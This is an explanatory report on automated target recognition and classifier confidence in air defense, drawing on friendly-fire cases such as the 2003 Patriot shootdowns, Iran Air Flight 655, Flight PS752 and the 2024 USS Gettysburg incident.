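# Automated target recognition: when its confidence can be trusted, and what friendly-fire incidents teach

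## How a machine's identification leads to a shot

Automated target recognition is software that detects objects in radar, camera or satellite data and assigns them to classes such as missile, aircraft or truck. Armed forces use it to find ships and vehicles in satellite images and to sort fast-moving objects in air defense. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, some loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, also use it, usually with a person approving the attack.

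Many of the well-documented mistakes come from air defense. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 countries operate air defense systems. The public record on one of these, the American Patriot, is unusually full. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, counts 18 countries that operate it. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station for the crew and several missile launchers.

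Recognition involves two tasks that people easily confuse. Classification means determining what kind of object something is, and identification means determining whether it is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. The Army manual *FM 44-100-2* lists them as separate functions of the Patriot radar. The Army's air defense manual *FM 3-01* (2020) points out that both sides in a war may fly the same type of aircraft. A crew can therefore know exactly what type of aircraft is approaching and still not know whether to shoot at it.

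With missiles, identifying what an object is tends to settle whose it is. If a ballistic missile is falling toward a base, nobody needs to ask which side fired it. That saves time, but it also means that a system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile will also mistake it for an enemy. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the battery's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions.

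### From radar contact to launch

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual from the system's early years, divides an engagement into nine steps, from searching for targets to checking whether the target was destroyed. Later versions of Patriot differ in detail, but the manual is a good guide to how a contact becomes a target.

The radar sweeps its assigned sector and receives an echo. Once the echo is stable, the software opens a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. The software reports the track to battalion headquarters, where another computer checks whether neighboring batteries are following the same object. If they are, the battery receives the identity they have already assigned, even if that identity is wrong.

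If no identity arrives that way, the battery's own software works one out from a point total. Behavior that fits a friendly aircraft, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, adds points. Entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar can subtract them. The software also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A valid reply to the encrypted query, Mode 4, immediately makes the track a "true friend" whatever its point total. A missing reply does not prove an aircraft hostile, because transponders can fail. The software recalculates the total every few seconds. A high total makes the track a friend or assumed friend, a low one makes it hostile, and anything between leaves it unknown. The Army supplied separate sets of point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight path can be identified differently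 depending on which set is in use.

Whether the system may fire at a track with that identity depends on an order from higher command. Under "weapons hold" it does not fire automatically. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at hostile tracks, and under "weapons free" it may also fire at unknown ones. It may never fire at tracks with any kind of friendly identity.

For an eligible track, the software estimates whether the object threatens something the battery defends and how many seconds remain to launch in time. It then places the track in a queue, which it re-sorts every second. Just before launch, it sends a final IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and a reply to one of the unencrypted queries puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is out of order, the software skips this check and continues toward launch.

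The crew can still abort the missile after launch, and switching off the radar also destroys the missile. When the missile reaches its target, the software marks a probable kill. If no person or system confirms the result within a set time, the software records "no kill" and considers the target for another shot.

### Consent and veto

Patriot crews work in one of two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the targets, but an operator must select each one and press the engage switch before the system fires. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. The crew sees the seconds remaining before launch, and the unit can set an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds that a target must spend in the queue before the system fires. At a setting of zero, the crew has no guaranteed time to intervene.

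Only semi-automatic mode requires human confirmation, meaning that a person must accept or reject the machine's identification before the weapon fires. This difference matters when an operator does nothing because they are confused or still on the radio to headquarters. Their inaction blocks the shot in semi-automatic mode but permits it in automatic mode.

Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, a required human approval becomes little more than a veto with a time limit. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Those conditions make automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without weighing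 other evidence.

People in the Army disagreed from the start about which mode Patriot should use. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode was a poor fit for a weapon that operates lower down, where the air is crowded and classification and identification errors are more likely. By his account, units were first given Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use the mode. Yet the 1987 manual lists automatic as the preferred mode, because the Army expected very intense air battles. Hawley still accepts that a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to manage each step, and that many missiles at once could overwhelm a crew. But a battery that must react to missiles in seconds may also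 have friendly aircraft overhead all day.

### Fixed rules and learned scores

The Patriot software of 2003 was a rule-based classifier, a program that compares measurements such as speed, altitude and heading with criteria engineers set in advance. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide. The Ministry of Defence describes these criteria as "very broad", and a Tornado descending toward its own airfield with no IFF reply met them. Hawley calls this kind of automation "brittle" because it works well on the cases its designers had in mind but unreliably on unusual or ambiguous ones.

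A learned classifier has no written criteria. Engineers give it thousands of labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the move toward such classifiers in synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground through cloud and darkness. Researchers began with physical models of how radar waves scatter off an object, moved on to features they designed by hand, such as an object's outline, and now mostly let neural networks find the features. The basic steps are still to find the regions of an image that may contain a target, then classify what is there.

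A typical learned classifier ends by producing one raw number for each class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. In an invented example, a classifier with three classes gives a contact raw numbers of 4.0 for missile, 1.5 for aircraft and 0.5 for drone. The scores are then 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

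The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 by an American warship in 1988 involved fixed rules and people reading displays, not learned classifiers. Many of their lessons still apply to systems that use learned classifiers, because much of what went wrong lay outside any classifier: how long the crew had to decide, what happened if nobody acted, and how much a missing IFF reply counted against an aircraft.

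British investigators thought the criteria were too broad and that the Army should have fitted them to the missiles Iraq was known to have. For a learned classifier, the equivalent is to choose training and test data that match the place where it will work. The investigators could compare the Tornado's flight with written criteria, but a learned classifier has none, so a reviewer depends far more on testing.

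### What a score of 0.90 means

The classifier labels the invented contact "missile" with a confidence score of 0.90. A confidence score is the number between 0 and 1 that a classifier attaches to its answer. Calibration is how well these scores match results. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.90 are right. Testers check calibration by comparing scores with known answers.

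A threshold is the score above which a system acts or recommends action. With a threshold of 0.85, a contact that scores above 0.85 for missile goes forward as a missile. Abstention means not classifying the contact, and either passing the case on or holding fire. A contact with scores of 0.50 for missile, 0.45 for aircraft and 0.05 for drone would be an obvious candidate for abstention.

Patriot's "unknown" was an early form of abstention, used when the software could not identify an aircraft. Whether it protected the aircraft depended on the firing rule in force. The system could not fire automatically on an unknown track under "weapons tight", but it could under "weapons free".

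An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the classifier's training data. Suppose the invented classifier's training examples included no gliders. A glider's three scores must still add up to 1, because the formula has no option for "none of these". One of those scores may well be 0.90.

The base rate is the share of all observed objects that are hostile. When it is low, most of a good classifier's alarms can be false. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Suppose a classifier scores every real missile above the alarm threshold, but also scores one friendly aircraft in 1,000 above it. Among 4,000 friendly aircraft and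 one missile, it would raise five alarms on average, four of them for friendly aircraft.

A score of 0.90 that was accurate on a test set with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft would therefore be far too high in that sky. There were also more chances for error than there were flights. With about 60 Patriot units in the theater, the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

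### Three wrong shots and a missed attack

A wrong shot can begin with any of three errors, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Taking a friend for an enemy leads to friendly fire, which hits one's own or allied forces by mistake, as happened with the Tornado. The remedies for this error are working transponders, corridors for returning aircraft, and "weapons hold" zones around refueling areas, which help friends show who they are or keep them out of the line of fire.

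Mistaking an airliner for a military target is a different problem, because airliners carry no encrypted military transponder. Bode and Watts examine three cases in which air defenses destroyed airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. To avoid this mistake, crews need other information, such as flight plans, the position of civil air routes and a line to air traffic control. They also need a way to record that a track is civilian. The U.S. Army manual of 1987 lists six possible identities for a track, four of them kinds of friend, but does not include "civilian".

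A false track corresponds to no real object. In 2003, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and a Patriot battery fired at it. Hawley explains that the interceptor, searching for the missile with its own seeker, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead. Better transponders would not have exposed the false track, because neither empty air nor an enemy missile answers an IFF query. The useful check is whether a separate sensor has detected the same object.

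Every safeguard against these errors makes it a little easier to miss a real attack. Patriot units engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Delay can also endanger the crew. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the battery had waited, its software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the plane's flight path changed. But if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting could have allowed it to destroy the radar and perhaps kill the people beside it.

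A broad restriction on firing can also prevent a system from stopping real threats. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask, and in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that needed to be intercepted.

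## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Up to 62 Patriot units took part in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, 40 of them American and 22 from four other countries. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no assignment to defend against aircraft, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles to protect themselves. Iraq's air force never took off. Yet within two weeks, Patriot units had shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen, and the pilot of a third jet had fired on a Patriot radar.

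In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked, "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?" Both times, the crews believed they were firing at a missile, so a rule against shooting at aircraft would not have saved anyone.

### The Tornado

The British jet was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, it had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. Their missile instantly killed both men aboard the jet, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

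The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarized, investigated why the Patriot battery received no IFF reply from the jet. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 reply before the engines started, and it had worked. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. There was a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Dallas television reporter who had traveled with the unit, another Patriot battery heard that the airmen were to blame. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment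 off.

All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, though a power failure on the plane might have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly plane with a broken transponder with a fuller picture of the air traffic around them.

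The people who planned the return routes also failed to account for where the Patriot batteries were. The Tornado's crew flew at the published speeds and heights, which took them within the battery's range.

American and British officials drew different conclusions. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training and the battery's isolation. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British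 explanation is more useful because transponders fail, and a rule that allows a crew to fire when a hidden electrical fault coincides with a routine descent will eventually kill someone.

The crew may have had less than the minute the British board estimated. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time available at less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments. Either way, a crew working through a borrowed radio link had little chance to ask anyone else what they were looking at.

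### A shot in the other direction

On March 24, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The day before, a Patriot crew had killed two men while responding to a supposed anti-radiation missile that did not exist. The Defense Science Board counts the F-16's attack as the third friendly-fire incident and attributes it to the belief that the battery was an enemy one. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing.

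By then, many allied pilots thought Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile, according to a history of the air war quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier Kitty Hawk, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

### The F/A-18

The battalion that killed White had been seeing false missile tracks since before the war. Riggs was in its operations center in Kuwait when an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the screens. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, a false track matched no aircraft. One officer wrote daily reports about the problem for higher command. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce the false tracks,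 so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had run into the same problem, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), confirms that Patriot sites across the region did not share what they knew about such anomalies.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. To get this without giving up automatic mode, they put the launchers on standby. The software could still pick targets, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready status.

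Just after midnight on April 2, White and another pilot were flying south after bombing Baghdad. Patriot batteries had moved up to the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to the capital where American intelligence expected missiles with chemical warheads. The crew of an E-3, a radar surveillance plane, was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. The Patriot software was also tracking them, but as unknown, and never matched its tracks to the E-3's, according to CNA (2018), a military research organization.

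Then a ballistic missile appeared on the Patriot screens. One battery reported it to the battalion's command center, which accepted the report. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected it and concluded that it was heading for the battery and nearby troops. Central Command found that the reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They had less reason for confidence than they thought, because the two batteries used the same type of equipment and could make the same mistake.

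The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command center, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or had forgotten it in the rush.

An operator could have called up the track's flight data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an airplane. Riggs's sources said the missiles had launched before anyone could check. CNA puts more blame on the operator who gave the order, saying the operator had not looked at the track data or followed the available reports that the jets were friendly. The control station's screen showed the target as a destroyed missile, and the crew was euphoric.

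### How the safeguard became a trigger

In automatic mode, the system launches as soon as all the conditions for a launch are met. Putting the launchers on standby removed only one of these conditions. The software had already classified the track, rated it a threat and selected it, so the system fired once the order made a launcher available.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
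| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator presses the engage switch |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at any eligible target unless someone stops it |

The same order therefore only prepares the launchers in semi-automatic mode but amounts to a decision to fire in automatic mode. The officer who gave the order was at battalion headquarters, while the launchers belonged to subordinate batteries, which made it easier to lose track of the mode.

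The arrangement also failed in the situation it was meant for. Commanders wanted a pause so that people could examine a track, but the pause lasted only while the launchers were unusable, and a crew that expects a chemical warhead in seconds will ready the launchers first. If the batteries had switched to semi-automatic before readying them, crews could still have examined the track, though this would have taken some time. Anyone who has to approve a hold on firing can test it by asking whether the system will fire if someone lifts the hold and does nothing more.

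According to Riggs's sources, at another battery about 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 also changed on the screen from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. That crew had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time. Their officers waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived.

### What remains in dispute

Nobody has publicly established what the radars detected before White died. The explanation that radar interference produced a false track comes from Hawley's 2017 account. Ten years earlier, Hawley had written that the system misclassified the jet, as the Defense Science Board, Central Command and CNA also concluded. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army wrote in its history of the war that electronic interference may have contributed.

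Misclassification looks more likely, since two radars in different places are more apt to detect the same airplane than to produce the same false missile track. The distinction matters for prevention because the E-3's report could have exposed a misclassification of White's jet, but there would have been nothing for the E-3 to identify if the track was a phantom. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the cause may never be known.

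The accounts of the order differ too. According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, while Hawley and CNA describe an order to ready the launchers. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, either order would have led to a launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, but Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a plain case of hindsight, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. The inquiry also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the published summary did not specify which ones.

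### Two wrong shots in eleven

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This gives the 18% friendly-fire rate that alarmed the Army. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was much lower, at two losses in some 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,000. The 18% measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, and 11 engagements are too few for it to be a good forecast for another war.

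The nine other engagements count in Patriot's favor. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defense "a substantial success". Earlier claims about Patriot gave reason to be skeptical of such verdicts. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scud missiles, then cut the number to 24, and a congressional study found good evidence for four at most, the Los Angeles Times reported. The evidence for 2003 was better, because other sensors had observed eight of the nine engagements.

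Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Patriot units did not engage 14 of them, and stopped none of the cruise missiles. Of those 14, four were out of range and one blew up soon after launch. The Army implied that at least three others were not heading for anything important.

Patriot crews had a reason to use automatic mode: they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, one of the short-range rockets in Iraq's arsenal. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system and operators who trust it. But it objected that this war involved only a handful of missiles, spread over a month among thousands of friendly flights.

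Distrust of the system can also be dangerous. A soldier whose battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war told Riggs they had wondered at first whether it was real. On the day after White's death, the screen at the battery at the center of the incident showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer believed the system and held their fire. They were right, as the tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but a crew that distrusted its system might also have failed to fire at a real volley.

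### Why the crews believed the machine

One of the three shortfalls the Defense Science Board named was that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly". This was no surprise, since the system had done badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

Another problem was that the air defense systems did not share a common picture. People assumed that Patriot, the E-3s and the Navy's ships routinely exchanged tracks and matched the ones that belonged to the same object. The links and software to do that did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone". The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the equipment to see a wider picture. In White's case, the correct identification was in the air defense network, but the Patriot system failed to attach it to the right track.

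The last shortfall was that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited a different kind of war from the one fought in 2003. The board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery did.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the inquiry files, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. They traced the shoot-downs mostly to decisions made years before the war.

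Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information never reached the people who wrote the training courses and procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

Patriot crews drilled the steps of an engagement until they could do them fast, and the Army certified them on that basis, but they got little practice in questioning a track. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Units also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. Douglas adds that crews knew very little about the settings loaded into Patriot before operations, or how those settings affected how it operated in combat.

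Patriot had seemed to defeat the Scuds in 1991, and confidence in the system persisted. The organization taught its people to trust it "without question", and users continued to believe that it would not mistake an airplane for a missile.

Hawley had a personal stake in these findings, because they vindicated a warning about automatic mode that he had given the Army in 1992 without effect. But the Defense Science Board and the Army's own inquiry criticized the training and the blind trust in the system in much the same way.

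CNA assigns responsibility more widely. Planners chose to put Patriot units in the Karbala Gap and not to set up corridors for returning aircraft. The E-3's crew did not work toward a common picture with the other units, and the Patriot operators did not tell higher headquarters what they were about to engage. In each case, people had a chance to prevent White's death before the last few seconds. CNA's account usefully corrects the board's call for more operator control, because the officer who readied the launchers had control and used it without checking.

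### What changed and what did not

The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

The Army accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command for engagements. Trainees now work through incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system to find out why it classified a track as it did. The Air Force still had its authority over Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

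The Army also wrote new software and tried out a larger battalion command post because it believed two people in a van should no longer make these decisions alone. From the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006, the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. Hawley found that simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent" in the test itself, as were the dropped and mismatched tracks that lead to it. The request to release the software nevertheless left the training problems mostly unaddressed.

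Part of the reason was bureaucratic. When an Army test exposed a fault in equipment, the program manager had to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. For faults in training, the evaluator could notify the commands responsible, but they did not have to reply.

By 2017 the Army had added new material to its old courses without making them much longer. Soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient at running an air battle. According to Hawley, errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

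## Other aircraft shot down by mistake, 1988 to 2026

In 2003, Patriot crews believed software that classified friendly jets as missiles. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner even though their consoles showed accurate data about it.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's airlines shared with its military. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard.

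The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles and can follow many objects at once. Aegis also records its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could compare the recordings with what the sailors said they had seen.

The tapes show the Airbus climbing steadily from takeoff, staying inside its assigned airway and answering IFF queries in Mode 3, which civil aircraft use. It was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the captain fired. But sailors in the combat information center, the room from which a captain directs the ship in battle, had reported that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacking plane would.

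The crew also thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. A sailor had reported a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code the crew associated with F-14s, but the tapes contain no such reply from the airliner. According to Fogarty, the sailor had pointed the IFF equipment at the airliner while it was still near the runway and left the equipment pointed there as the plane flew on. The equipment did not follow a moving track unless someone adjusted it, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

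Once the crew had heard the plane called an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit. Fogarty's report calls this "scenario fulfillment" and suggests that stress led sailors to unconsciously distort data. Several checks could have corrected them. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it, and the plane had left 27 minutes late. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the Vincennes's captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same plane, judged it no threat. The Vincennes broadcast warnings on civil and military distress frequencies but got no reply.

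The captain had less than four minutes to decide, in the middle of a gun battle. Holding fire had recently proved deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had never fired in its own defense.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This makes the shootdown a poor example of automation bias, although people often cite it as one. Fogarty's conclusion about Aegis holds for the radar, but the displays made it hard to tell whether a plane was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read a number off a small screen, remember it, and compare it with the next one. The investigation led to a recommendation that the Navy improve how Aegis displayed altitude.

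Some later analysts blame the software more. Aegis first gave the airliner one track number, then switched to the number the Sides had assigned. The old number later went to an American warplane descending far away. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. That would explain the false reports of a descent without assuming that the sailors distorted what they read, but it is still conjecture that they typed the old number.

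### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

Early on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenses prepared for a counterattack. Tehran's main airport stayed open, and at 6:12 a.m. a Boeing 737 took off for Kyiv. A Revolutionary Guard crew with a Tor, a short-range air defense vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles, fired at the plane twice, killing all 176 people aboard.

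Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, in its final report of March 2021, traced the mistake to a move the vehicle had made during the night. The crew must realign the system to north after such a move. They did this wrongly, so every direction on the operator's display was off by 107 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the vehicle and flying away from the airport, but the display showed it to the west-southwest and approaching.

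The operator took the plane for a hostile target and tried to report it to the command center, but the message did not get through. Procedures prohibited firing without an answer, but the operator fired a missile about 45 seconds after detecting the plane and fired again half a minute later.

The radar had detected a real object and measured its distance correctly, but the crew had given it the wrong reference direction. An operator looking at the track could not see that anything was wrong. The same error affected every track, so comparing the display with the known position of one airliner would have exposed it. A classifier's confidence score would not have helped, because it does not measure whether the sensor is aligned.

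The misalignment in Iran's account does not explain why the operator fired without permission or mistook a climbing airliner for an attacker. In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but it criticized Iran for concentrating on the operator and saying little about the commanders who had left the airspace open. Neither report attributes the mistake to automated recognition. The operator made the identification, and the missing safeguards were a check of the alignment, a working line to the command center and a way to know which airliners were due.

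### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Navy released its investigation of the friendly-fire incident on December 4, 2025. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the official summary. Reporters who read the 152-page document have published much more of it, though the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions.

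The Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). On the night of December 21, the Truman's jets made their first attack on the Houthis, the Iran-backed rebels in Yemen who had been firing at ships for more than a year. Nobody from the Gettysburg had helped plan the attack, and members of the cruiser's watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

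The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, was surprised by the change and called superiors to voice concern. Air Force Times reported that some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets came back, and that observers on the cruiser came to believe all friendly aircraft had landed. Anything still flying toward the carrier therefore looked like an attack.

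At least three jets were still in the air. One had been refueling other planes and was on its landing approach when the pilot saw a missile rise from the Gettysburg. The pilot assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned toward the jet. Both crew members ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

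The cruiser had several ways to recognize these jets, and all of them were impaired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest description:

- **IFF.** Sailors described frozen displays, missing replies in Mode 5, the newest encrypted mode, and replies that the system failed to match to tracks.
- **Link 16.** Over this data link, friendly aircraft automatically report who and where they are. It had worked poorly for weeks, and that evening it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. GMT. The cruiser fired at 11:25.
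- **The ship's own radar.** A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, and the crew had to reduce radar coverage to protect it. They restored full coverage only shortly before the shots.
- **The radar plane.** An E-2D Hawkeye was overhead to watch the airspace, but its radar was also malfunctioning.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account of the investigators' report in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Some sailors had clearly noticed, but the watch had just changed, and the sailors who took over did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

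The jets therefore appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Their reliance differed from that of the Patriot crews in 2003, who accepted a false label of "missile", because on the published evidence the Gettysburg's equipment gave the jets no identity. The crew mistakenly treated the missing friendly reply as information about the aircraft, when the ship's own faults had caused it.

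### Five minutes without an order

Information that could have saved the jets was available elsewhere in the carrier group. At 11:25 the group's legal officer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the admiral, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. Some people called for a cease-fire, but their calls went ignored or unheard. The two launches were about a minute apart, so only an almost immediate order could have kept the cruiser from firing on the second jet. For the rest of the five minutes, the safety of the third jet and any other aircraft in the pattern depended on the cruiser's crew recognizing the mistake themselves.

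The investigators thought sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to the passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The sailors lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and continuing to speak up, when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

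This resembles the death of Nathan White in 2003, when a radar plane's crew correctly identified his jet but the identification never reached the people about to fire. Unlike the Patriot batteries, the Navy ship had superiors who could listen in and overrule it. This protects an aircraft only if a superior notices the mistake and interrupts a subordinate who may be defending the ship from a real missile.

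### The captain or the software

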